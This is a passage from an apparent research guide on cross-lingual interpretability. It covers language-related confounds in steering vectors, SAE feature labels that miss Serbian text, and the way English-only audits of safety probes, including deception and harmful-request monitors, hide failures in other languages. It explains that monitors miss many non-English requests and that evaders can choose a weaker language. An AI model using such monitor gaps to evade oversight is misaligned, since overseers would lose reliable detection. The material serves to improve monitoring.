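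Alternatively, the English vectors may be better estimated. Ten sentences per word is a small sample, and Llama's tokeniser splits the target words into an average of 1.4 tokens in English but 1.8 to 2.1 in the other languages, which may make the vectors for those languages noisier. Suppose English and Dutch share the same true direction for a word. If noise leaves the English vector with a cosine of 0.94 to that direction and the Dutch vector with 0.85, and the errors are independent, the two vectors will have a cosine of about 0.94 × 0.85 = 0.80. The English vector would also steer better, even in Dutch, so noise alone could explain both main results.

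Adding the matching language vector made the topic vectors from different languages more similar. Noise is a poorer explanation for this finding, which suggests that the topic vectors differ partly in a systematic, language-related way.

How strongly a model's middle layers favour English may also depend on the model's size. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, compared the probabilities that intermediate layers give to an answer in English and in the language of the prompt. The middle layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models favoured English, but the 27-billion-parameter model favoured the prompt's language from layer 22 onwards. Schut and colleagues found a high share of English in Gemma-2-27B. The two results seem to conflict, but both could be right because the studies used different measures. Schut and colleagues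 counted a word if its English equivalent appeared in the decoded layers, whereas Lim and colleagues compared the two languages' probabilities at each layer.

A fair test would compare English and Dutch vectors that are equally reliable. A researcher can measure reliability by splitting the sentences in half, building a vector from each half and computing the cosine between the two, then add Dutch sentences until the Dutch vectors are as reliable as the English ones. If the English vectors lose their advantage, it came from better estimation, but if they keep it, including for words that are a single token in both languages, that would be evidence for the English-like space. Another test would use a model trained mostly on Chinese, where Chinese vectors should steer Dutch output best if the same explanation holds.

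### What language vectors can do

To check a steering vector for English, a developer needs a direction that represents the difference between English and the target language. A language vector provides one. The developer runs parallel texts through the model and subtracts the average activations:

u = (mean of h on English texts) − (mean of h on their Swahili translations) ≈ μ_en − μ_sw

Here the content is the same on both sides and approximately cancels, leaving the language.

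Language vectors can control which language a model writes in. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests this with 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, which native speakers corrected after machine translation. The model receives a question in one language while the researchers steer it towards answering in another. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of two measures: how often the answer is in the intended language and how relevant it is to the question. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

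| Target language | Instruction in English | Difference in means | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.4 | 97.6 | 92.3 |
| Greek | 82.3 | 88.4 | 9.0 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 | 8.4 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 | 6.1 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 | 5.8 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Average of all 32 | 67.7 | 84.5 | 48.6 |

Difference in means worked best overall, but in Swahili, Georgian and Maltese it did much worse than telling the model which language to use. The probes' weights steered poorly in many languages, although the probes identified languages with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. A developer should use a difference in means to check for English, but be cautious about a reassuring result in Georgian or Maltese, because the language vector controls those languages poorly.

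Language vectors also reflect how languages are related. In *CLaS-Bench*, the vectors for Romance languages resemble one another, as do those for Germanic languages and those for Slavic languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* found similar groups among the vectors for 21 languages, and a component common to all of them.

In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Llama-3.1-8B received worked mathematics examples in English, followed by a question in another language. Adding the target language's vector to the examples raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 65.9%. The vector of the most similar language gave 63.6%, only slightly more than the 62.4% from a random vector.

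Some of the similarity between language vectors comes from how researchers compute them. *SteerEval* (2026), which steers models that score summaries, found that vectors leading from different languages to English were fairly similar, and that one averaged vector worked at least as well as language-specific ones in nearly all its tests. Every vector that leads to English contains the English mean, μ_en, so any two of them would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the language means were equally far from a common centre and lay at right angles to one another around it.

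### Measuring the overlap

The developer should compute the language vector at the layer where they plan to steer, then find its cosine with the steering vector. Let û and v̂ be the two vectors scaled to length one, with û pointing from Swahili to English. If their cosine is 0.3, then

v̂ = 0.3û + ṽ

where ṽ is at right angles to û. The squared length of v̂ is 0.3² + 0.91 = 1, so 9% of it lies along the language direction.

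Two random directions in a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016, so 0.3 is far above chance. Vectors computed from the same texts with shuffled labels give a stricter comparison than random directions, as they do in steering tests.

Whether 9% matters depends on the steering strength. Suppose the English and Swahili means are 10 units apart. Adding v̂ at strength 20 moves the activations 0.3 × 20 = 6 units towards English, or 60% of the distance between the means. At strength 2, it moves them only 6% of the distance.

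Punglia and colleagues found that much of what differs between two languages lies outside the directions between their means, so a cosine near zero doesn't rule out English content. A second quick check is to multiply the steering vector by the model's output matrix and list the words whose scores it raises most.

In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein ran this check on dictionary features for slang in Gemma-2-9B. Even features that distinguished slang only in Hebrew or Russian often raised the scores of English words. The model may represent informality in an English-like way, but the result may also reflect the SAEs the features came from, which Schut and colleagues say were trained mainly on English.

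### Counting language switches

Next, the developer should steer the model on prompts in the target language and count how often the output switches to another language. A language-identification program can detect the switches, but it should check each sentence, since a response may switch partway through. The same count without steering is the baseline.

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) steered models with features from high-resource languages and found that the share of segments in the intended language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in 37 of 40 settings. By contrast, Kialy and colleagues found that about 10% of completions steered with their slang features were in the wrong language. These switches were mostly towards English and were more common at high steering strengths.

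A switch to English doesn't prove that the steering vector contains English. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found the main direction separating Chinese from English activations in Qwen3.5-2B and set every activation's position along it to the midpoint. Doing this at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly fell back to English. A steering vector that only weakens the signal for Chinese could have the same effect.

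The usual control, steering with random vectors, shows how many language switches come from general disruption. In Srivastav's test at layer 18, steering towards English cut the Chinese share to 0.1%, while random vectors left it at 87%. Random vectors caused more drift in the late layers of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

Language switches can also distort the measured effect on behaviour. The models that Aziz and colleagues studied refused harmful requests much less often in low-resource languages. Moving a Swahili response towards English might therefore increase refusals even if the vector contained nothing about harm. An automatic judge that detects refusals better in English would make the increase look larger than it is.

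### Removing the language component

To find out whether the language component is responsible, the developer can subtract it and steer again:

ṽ = v̂ − (v̂·û)û

The developer should also steer with û alone. For small pushes, the approximation from the previous section gives

effect of v̂ ≈ effect of ṽ + 0.3 × (effect of û)

Suppose v̂ raises the log-odds of refusal by 2, and û raises them by 3 at the same strength. The language component then contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, nearly half of the effect, although it makes up only 9% of v̂'s squared length.

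The new vector's length is √0.91, or about 0.95, so a small loss of effect may be due only to the shorter length. Scaling the vector back to length one corrects for this.

| Effect on behaviour after removal | Switches to English after removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Fewer | The language component caused the switches and isn't needed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The switches come from other English content or general disruption |
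| Weaker | Fewer | Moving towards English caused part of the effect |
| Weaker | Unchanged | The language direction also carried part of the concept |

Removing the component may not stop the switches. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used the same formula on vectors that induce one behaviour and cause another as a side effect, removing their overlap with the side effect's direction. The edited vectors still induced the intended behaviour, but they could still induce the side effect too. Later layers can turn a push in one direction into changes in others, so removing the overlap at one layer doesn't guarantee that the side effect will be absent from the output.

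### Averaging vectors from several languages

A developer can also build one vector in each of several languages and average them, instead of removing English from a single vector. The shared part stays the same, while the parts specific to each language partly cancel. If those parts are independent and equally large, averaging five vectors reduces the squared length of the language-specific part to a fifth of what it is in one vector. These parts cancel less when the languages are related, so Spanish, Turkish and Chinese would make a better set than Spanish, Portuguese and Italian.

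Averaging vectors over several languages can help most in the languages where English vectors work worst. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that on Gemma-3, vectors built only from English word lists lost more of their effect in Icelandic, Basque and Sundanese than vectors built from several languages. The model still tended towards neutral text with the multilingual vectors.

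Averaging vectors across languages can also discard something useful. In the figurative-language experiments, Liu and colleagues removed the shared direction from a language's own vector, and steering with the remainder still produced more figurative text than no steering in 52 of 88 combinations of model, language and figure of speech. Some of that remainder may be information about how the language forms its idioms, which an average over other languages would lack.

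Kialy and colleagues were stricter, keeping only features that ranked among the 100 most associated with slang in all three of English, Hebrew and Russian. Ten features at layer 20 qualified, compared with an average of fewer than one when the labels were shuffled. Steering with these features made text less formal in all six languages not used to choose them, including Japanese and Amharic. The language switches reported above occurred with these shared features, so choosing features common to several languages doesn't prevent drift towards English.

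### What removal may cost

The language direction may contain information about more than language. Choenni and Shutova found grammatical information in language means, and parallel texts can differ in formality or translation quality. Subtracting û from a steering vector removes any such information along with the English. Removing the direction from the model's own activations is riskier. In Srivastav's experiment, this made Chinese output collapse. A developer who wants to clean a steering vector should therefore change only the vector.

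The vector may also work partly because it pushes the model towards English. Lim and colleagues found that adding a vector towards English improved smaller models' answers to multiple-choice questions in other languages, while pushing the opposite way made the answers clearly worse. If a safety vector works in Swahili partly because it moves the model towards English, removing the English component could lead the model to answer harmful requests in fluent Swahili.

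In that case, the developer could keep the English component and add a separate vector that steers towards Swahili, as Schut and colleagues did with their topic vectors. In one of Srivastav's examples, steering changed a refusal from Spanish to English but the model still refused, so language and refusal can sometimes be controlled separately. But adding the Swahili vector could cancel the push towards English that made the safety vector work, so the developer would need to test the two vectors together on harmful and harmless prompts.

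## Checking whether feature labels written from English hold in other languages

Most people who use a dictionary feature know it only by its label. An auditor looking for deception searches thousands of labels, picks the feature marked "deception" and watches when it fires. If that label came from English examples, it is evidence that the feature responds to deception in English, but it doesn't indicate whether the feature also responds to deception in Serbian.

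### How researchers make and score labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used labelling method. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then showed a language model 40 short passages that activated the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a brief description. Labels based only on the passages with the strongest activations were concise and fitted those passages well, but missed much of the other text that activated the feature. Labels based on a wider sample were sometimes too vague to be useful.

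Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, has a standard prompt that gives the labelling model 24 tokens around a feature's strongest activations and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. For Gemma-3-27B, Neuronpedia's passages come from a version of the Pile, a large public text collection. *The Pile* (2021) estimates that 97.4% of the original collection is English, though its language detection was approximate.

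Suppose a feature responds equally strongly in every language, and the labelling model is given the feature's 20 strongest passages from such a collection. On average, 19.5 of them will be in English, and there is a 59% chance that all 20 will be. If the feature responds even slightly more strongly in English, the examples will probably include no other languages. The labelling model then can't determine, for example, whether a feature responds to airports in any language or only in English text.

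The usual label scores don't reveal the difference either. In detection scoring, a second language model reads the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activated the feature. Both tests normally use passages from the same kind of text as the labelling step. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, computed both scores on the Pile. A feature could fire on every English mention of an airport and on none in any other language. If airports come up equally often in all languages, 97.4% of the Pile passages that match the label "airports" will activate that feature, so the label will score almost perfectly.

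*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* is an exception, because it scored labels on text from 15 languages. It covered 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that respond mainly to one language. When a label predicted that a feature would fire, it was right 85% of the time on average, but the labels predicted only 64% of the cases in which features did fire. According to the paper, the labels miss weaker examples because they describe the strongest ones, which often come from only one or a few languages.

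One Thai feature in that study was labelled as responding to the word "Thailand". But the study selected only features that were active in at least 98% of the example texts in some language, and far fewer than 98% of ordinary Thai sentences mention Thailand. The label probably describes only the text that activates the feature most strongly, while the feature responds more weakly to Thai text in general.

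### The same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian

Karne tested directly whether labelled features keep working in other languages. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one script to the other letter by letter without losing information.

The study used 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational texts and travel guides, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Every sentence had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded, in every layer, which of an SAE's 16,384 features were active at the last token.

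To compare two texts, Karne used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. If one text activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 3, 4 and 5, they share two features out of five, so the overlap is 0.4. These are the averages over all layers:

| Difference between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
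| Wording only (English and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a text activated about 22 features on average. For two sets of that size, an overlap of 0.39 means about 13 shared features, and 0.13 means about five. Many features therefore respond to meaning across languages, but much of the set still changes. Overlap also depends on model size. Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), a smaller study with 30 sets of sentences, found that the overlap between the two Serbian scripts rose from 0.50 in a model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in one with 27 billion.

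Karne then looked at individual features, taking every one that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Before the test, a language model removed a third of these because their labels described something other than a topic or meaning, such as spelling or formatting.

The miss rate is the share of these feature–sentence pairs in which the feature doesn't fire on another version of the sentence. For example, if an "airport" feature qualifies on four sentences and fires on the Serbian versions of three, its miss rate in Serbian is 25%. Karne reports these rates at the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels:

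| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "airport" fired on a sentence about Timbuktu's airport in English, Russian and Serbian Latin script, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Sometimes the failure was in Latin script instead. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on every version of a sentence about infectious diseases except the one in Serbian Latin script.

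As a control, Karne tested the same features on the unrelated sentences. At layer 53 they stayed off about 95% of the time. At layer 16 they fired on more than a fifth of the sentences, so firing on a translation is weaker evidence at that layer that the feature responds to meaning.

### How much of the gap is real

The difference between the two Serbian scripts is the most reliable of these results. Both versions contain the same words in the same order, so neither a difference in meaning nor a translation error can explain why features miss Cyrillic more often. At layer 53, the miss rate in Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate in Latin, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.48. The ratio was almost the same when Karne used labels from a different language model. It also grew with depth in the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

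Karne suggests that the model has seen less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script, which fits an estimate that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin letters. Tokenisation could also contribute, since the Cyrillic sentences need about 14% more tokens. Sentences with a larger difference in token count had only slightly less overlap between the scripts (correlation of −0.17). But that test averaged overlap over all layers, so it doesn't rule out an effect on the misses at layer 53.

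The comparison between languages is less certain because of how Karne selected the features. Suppose a model has 100 features for a topic. Seventy fire in English, Russian and Serbian, 15 fire only in English and Russian, and 15 fire only in English and Serbian. Russian and Serbian then have 85 features each. But if we keep only features that fire in English and Russian, we drop the 15 that fire only in English and Serbian. All 85 remaining features fire in Russian, but 15 of them don't fire in Serbian, so the selection alone gives Serbian a miss rate of 18%.

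Karne therefore treats the size of the cross-language results as an upper bound. The study's headline figure is that features miss Serbian up to four times as often as English. It compares the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts at layer 53 (30.1%) with the rate for the English paraphrases (7.3%). The features miss Serbian only about twice as often as Russian, and both comparisons favour the languages Karne used to choose the features. The ratio between the two scripts' miss rates avoids this bias because Karne used neither script to choose features.

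Some of the misses also reflect problems with the label more than with Serbian. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand and found that the label fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence unrelated to its label, so the label was incomplete even in English. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Karne didn't inspect the successful cases in the same way, so a corrected miss rate can't be calculated.

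Reading only the last token may also exaggerate the problem for some uses. A feature might fire on the Serbian word for "airport" in the middle of a sentence and be inactive by the end. Karne's test would count that as a miss, even though a monitor that checks every token would detect the feature.

### Why a feature might not fire

A miss may mean only that the feature's signal became weaker. In these SAEs, a feature fires when its score passes a threshold learned in training. At layer 31, the median active feature scored 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of active features scored less than 10% above theirs. A 10% drop in every score would therefore switch off more than one active feature in ten, and a 40% drop would switch off about half. If weaker signals explain the misses, a developer could recover many of them by lowering the threshold for Serbian, as with any other probe.

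Another possibility, which Karne raises as a limitation, is that a more general feature fires instead. A feature for mice might stay off on a Serbian sentence about mice while a feature for animals fires. The model would still represent much of the content, so the inactive mouse feature wouldn't show that the model had failed to understand the sentence. But an auditor who watches only that feature would miss the mention of mice.

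A feature specific to one language, such as the Chinese one mentioned in the first section, could also activate in place of the labeled feature on some text in that language. When Deng and colleagues removed a language's two most specific features from a model's activations, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language, with far less effect on other languages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, language-specific features were mostly in the middle to late layers, deeper than the most widely shared ones. This is consistent with Serbian misses increasing with depth, although that paper didn't include Serbian.

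*LangFIR* (2026) typically found fewer than five language-specific features per language in Llama 3.1 8B, and the fewest for English. It suggests that general concepts are entangled with the model's representation of English. If so, some features that appear to represent a general concept may partly depend on the text being English and would fire less reliably in Serbian.

Comparing the features active on the English and Serbian versions of the same sentence would help separate these explanations. If the feature active in English is just below its threshold in Serbian, the signal is weaker there. A broader feature active in both versions may cover the missing content, and a feature active only in Serbian may be specific to that language.

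### Toxicity classifiers that use many features

If other features take over when one fails, a classifier that reads the whole dictionary might transfer better than any single feature. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, built such classifiers for toxic text in five languages. They added up each feature's activations over a text, converted the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the results. The models were two versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. (The paper lists French among the five languages in its description of the data but German in its results.)

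Classifiers trained and tested in the same language always did best, with an F1 score above 0.99 in English. The English-trained classifiers scored 15–20% lower in Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained in those languages. The gap stayed about the same with less training data. Using many features therefore doesn't remove the gap, though training on English may have given little weight to the features that matter in other languages.

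Gallifant and colleagues also translated the texts into English before classifying them. The translations didn't close the gap, and English-trained classifiers sometimes did better on the original texts. Good translations should have closed it if the only problem were that the features failed to respond to other languages. The translations may have softened or removed insults. The datasets may also differ in what they count as toxic, which would make an English-trained classifier look worse regardless of how the features behaved. Shifted scores could explain some of the loss in F1 too.

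Classifiers that used the entire dictionary got the highest scores, but classifiers that used only a few features did better on average across languages and layers. Those features were chosen by how much their average activation differed between toxic and non-toxic text.

### Features that fire in every language but have little effect

Like a direction that makes a good probe but a poor steering vector, a feature can fire reliably in several languages and still do little to the model's output. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested this with features that an earlier study had linked to starting a translation. That study had used English instructions and translated only from English. Nguyen and colleagues searched for such features in Gemma 2 2B in four settings:

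- English to Chinese, with instructions in English
- Chinese to English, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in English

To be selected, a feature had to be active at a particular point in the prompt in more than 60% of cases and rank among the 50 strongest there. Removing it also had to shift the model's activations in nearly the same direction each time. 22 features met these criteria in all four settings.

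The team then doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, while the model translated 862 new examples. A feature that starts translation should improve the translations when doubled and worsen them when set to zero. Only one feature, at layer 10, did this consistently. Doubling it raised the score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and setting it to zero lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. The other 21 had effects that were small, inconsistent or in the wrong direction.

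The successful feature worked well beyond the settings used to find it. Doubling it improved translation in all 23 language combinations the team tested, and removing it made translation worse in all of them. The feature seems to affect whether the model translates at all. When instructed in English to translate into Chinese, Gemma 2 failed to produce a translation 35.6% of the time. Doubling the feature reduced this to 21.9%, and removing it raised it to 52.9%. Doubling the feature had little effect on summarisation or on finding names in text, so it doesn't simply improve the model's use of other languages.

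In Gemma 3 4B, 22 features again passed the rule, and again one of them worked in both directions. Removing one of the others, at layer 12, lowered translation quality by 10 to 20 points in all four settings, much more than removing the successful feature did. Doubling the layer 12 feature also made translation worse, so it doesn't simply turn translation up or down, but the model evidently depends on it.

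Most of the features that failed this test had little effect even with English instructions and English source text, so they had no clear function of this kind to lose in another language.

### A procedure for checking labels

A developer can't check every feature in a large dictionary, but can check the few that an audit relies on.

1. **Collect parallel sentences for each feature.** Half should contain the labelled concept, and the other half should be similar sentences without it. Prepare them like a probe's test data, with speakers checking the labels and every script in use. Choose the sentences by their content, not by whether the feature fires on the English versions, because that would favour English in the results.

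2. **Run the feature on all versions.** Record whether it fires on any token, and also its highest score before the threshold. Include English paraphrases, to show how often the feature misses when only the wording changes.

3. **Report miss rates by language and script.** Next to each one, report how often the feature fires on sentences without the concept, since a feature that fires on everything never misses. With 100 sentences that contain the concept, a miss rate of 25% has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

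4. **Look for the cause.** Use the scores from before the threshold to compute an AUROC in each language. If it is high where the miss rate is also high, try a lower threshold for that language. If the AUROC is low, look for other features that respond to the concept there, and consider monitoring them together.

5. **Add non-English examples to the labelling step.** Karne suggests drawing a feature's strongest examples from several languages, though nobody has yet shown how much this helps. The developer should take a fixed number from each language, because in one combined pool the strongest examples could still all be English. The new label should then get a separate detection score in each language. If the feature still misses often in Serbian Cyrillic, the label should state that.

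6. **Test interventions separately.** If the developer also plans to steer the model with the feature, they should strengthen and remove it in each language and measure how the output changes.

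## Deciding what an audit tested only in English may claim

The absence of an alarm from a probe is evidence of safety only if the probe would have raised one for something unsafe. Suppose 10% of the conversations an auditor examines involve deception, and in English a probe catches 97.7% of these while wrongly flagging 2.3% of the honest ones. An English conversation without an alarm then has only a 0.3% chance of being deceptive. If the probe does no better than guessing in Urdu, an Urdu conversation without an alarm looks the same in the log but still has a 10% chance of being deceptive, as it did before the audit.

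People tend to notice false alarms because blocked users complain and reviewers read the flagged messages, but misses cause no complaints. Misses by dictionary features are also easy to overlook, since a feature's label doesn't show that it often fails to fire in Serbian.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which tested a model's responses rather than a probe, shows how an English-only audit can miss unsafe behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful prompts in English. The same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe responses out of 375, or 9.3%.

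### How totals hide a failing language

Testing other languages doesn't help much if the auditor reports only a total. Take the earlier example of shifted scores, where a probe catches 97.7% of harmful requests in English and 69.1% in another language. If 5% of harmful requests are in the other language, the overall detection rate is

0.95 × 97.7% + 0.05 × 69.1% = 96.3%

The probe's overall detection rate is only 1.4 points below its rate in English. In a test with 1,000 harmful requests, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the drop could easily be mistaken for noise. But the probe misses 30.9% of harmful requests in the second language, thirteen times its miss rate in English, and that language accounts for 41% of all misses. If the probe caught no harmful requests in that language, its overall detection rate would still be 92.8%.

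The 5% share may not last either, because people trying to evade a monitor can choose their language. If half of all harmful requests came in the weaker language, the same probe would catch 83.4% of them.

Reviewing only the flagged messages can be even more misleading. If one request in 100 is harmful, about 30% of the alarms in English are genuine, compared with 97% in the other language, where lower scores remove nearly all the false alarms along with many of the true ones. A reviewer who reads only those messages would conclude that the probe works better in the other language.

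Sabadin and colleagues found this pattern in a real moderation model, which reads text rather than activations. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 20% of harmless test cases in romanised Hindi, compared with 26% in English, and this was the lowest rate of the eleven languages. But it also missed 77% of implicit hate in romanised Hindi, compared with 9% in English, and this was the highest rate. Someone who checked only false alarms would conclude that the model worked best in romanised Hindi.

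Improvements can be just as uneven across languages. AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.84 in English between the smallest version of Qwen3Guard and the 8-billion-parameter one, but stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi. An auditor who rechecked only English after such an upgrade would see the improvement but miss the lack of progress in romanised Hindi.

### What published work on monitoring probes reports

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed the probes in user-facing versions of Google's model. The probes in the paper detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper reports four false alarm rates and five miss rates, which separate short prompts from long ones, single messages from longer conversations, and plain attacks from jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safeguards). None of these rates is for a particular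 language, and the paper doesn't name the languages of its test prompts.

The results for long prompts show why such a breakdown matters. One probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks in very long prompts, while raising no false alarms on harmless long prompts. Yet its overall error was 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite prompted to do the same job. The overall figure hides the failure because it weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. The failure is visible only because the team also reported long prompts separately. A probe could fail just as badly in one language without much effect on the total.

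Kramár and colleagues also chose one threshold per probe, using all their validation data together. If scores are lower in some language, this procedure would not correct for it. Thresholds can fail to carry over even within one language. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset of harmful requests didn't work on another, and advises anyone deploying such a probe to recalibrate it on their own data.

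McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of language in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes use Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. GPT-4o wrote the 8,000 training texts, of which 4,862 were in English and about 1,000 each in Hindi, German and French. When the team trained a probe on one language and tested it on another, language had no significant effect on accuracy.

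This is evidence of transfer, but the test was easy. GPT-4o wrote the test texts in the same way, and probes scored above 0.99 AUROC on this synthetic data. As we saw with the deception probes, a probe's direction can change a lot before a score this high drops. On six outside datasets, the average AUROC was 0.916. One of these, Aya Redteaming, comes from a multilingual project, and the probe scored 0.90 on it. But the paper gives a single score for all 1,513 prompts and doesn't list their languages. The dataset's labels were also the least certain, and human raters agreed on only 58% of prompts in a small check.

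The detection rates were much less impressive than the AUROC. At a threshold that allowed a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases on average. A report that gave only the AUROC would have hidden this.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) say that they ran all the deception-probe experiments in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* in English and that transfer to other languages is an open question. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B by pairing the same factual statements with honest and deceptive instructions. The wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. On one set of lies, probes trained with the standard wording had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while those trained with a wording about lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697.

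A same-language baseline is harder to build because a probe's performance can depend on how its instructions are worded. If a researcher translates one pair of instructions into Urdu and the resulting probe fails, the cause may be the wording rather than the model's representation of deception in Urdu. The researcher would need to try several wordings, ideally written by Urdu speakers.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the company's first to compare a model's accuracy in English and in several low-resource languages. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with dictionary features and other interpretability methods as part of its alignment assessment. Neither disclosure gives a probe's or feature's miss rate by language. That rate can't be inferred from a gap in the model's accuracy,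 because the performance of the Urdu-trained hallucination detectors fell much less than the models' accuracy did. If a safety conclusion depends on a probe or feature, readers of a card need its miss rate in each language.

### The case for using a probe that nobody has tested in a language

English-trained probes sometimes transfer almost perfectly, as the prompt-injection probe did in Chinese. Balani and Panda's probes lost less than 0.04 AUROC in high-resource languages, even on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. An English result is therefore a reasonable first guess at how well a probe will rank French prompts, but not at how many it will flag.

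A probe can also stay informative where the model fails to refuse harmful requests, as the harmfulness direction from Aziz and colleagues did in low-resource languages. Switching off an untested probe in such a language could remove one of the few working safeguards. It makes sense to keep the probe running, as long as nobody treats the absence of alarms as evidence of safety.

Developers can also set cautious thresholds. Anthropic says it designed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block some harmless requests in order to leave a wider safety margin. In the worked example, lowering the probe's threshold from 2 to 1 would raise detection in the weaker language from 69% to 93%, but it would also raise the share of harmless English requests flagged from 2.3% to 16%.

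A probe is rarely the only safeguard. Anthropic's description also lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that combining probes with separate classifiers improved performance, apparently because they detect different signals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a text classifier trained on data in 46 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Its developers translated harmful requests and matching harmless ones from English, but not the attack patterns that disguise a request, which they considered specific to English. Such a classifier could help in some languages where a probe is weak, though its labels also come from English.

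A second check tends to help less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two checks both run on every request, and each misses 31% of harmful requests in some language. If their errors are independent, about 10% of harmful requests get past both. If both checks were trained mainly on English, they may miss the same requests, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 31%.

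It also depends on which requests reach the second check. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 use a probe to screen all traffic and send flagged conversations to a trained classifier. The system that Kramár and colleagues studied blocks requests with high scores, allows those with low scores and sends those in between to a language model. The table applies both designs to the worked example, treating scores from 1 to 3 as intermediate. The results are illustrations, not estimates for Claude or Gemini.

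| Which requests get a second check | Harmful English requests let through without it | Harmful requests in the weaker language let through without it |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 0% | 0% |
| Those scoring above 2 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Those scoring between 1 and 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% |

If only flagged requests reach the second check, even a perfect one can't catch the 30.9% that the first check didn't flag. Sending requests with intermediate scores to the second check is much safer, but 62% of harmful requests in the weaker language then depend on it, compared with 16% in English. The auditor would therefore need to test the second check in that language too.

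### Translating into English first

A developer could also translate each message into English, run the translation through the model and apply the probe there. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), cites support for this approach from Bell and colleagues, who found that for most low-resource languages, translating text into English before classifying it as toxic or not worked better than using a multilingual classifier. That comparison didn't test probes, however, and translation didn't close the gap for the toxicity classifiers that Gallifant and colleagues built from dictionary features.

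The review also cites Shukla and colleagues, who found that harms with several components often change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss unsafe content that depends on culture. In the worked example, translation must preserve the harm in about 70% of harmful requests to match the uncorrected probe. If it preserves the harm in 90%, the probe catches 88% of harmful requests. Resetting the threshold would restore the full 97.7% without translation. Translation therefore makes the most sense where the probe ranks the original texts badly, so a new threshold can't help.

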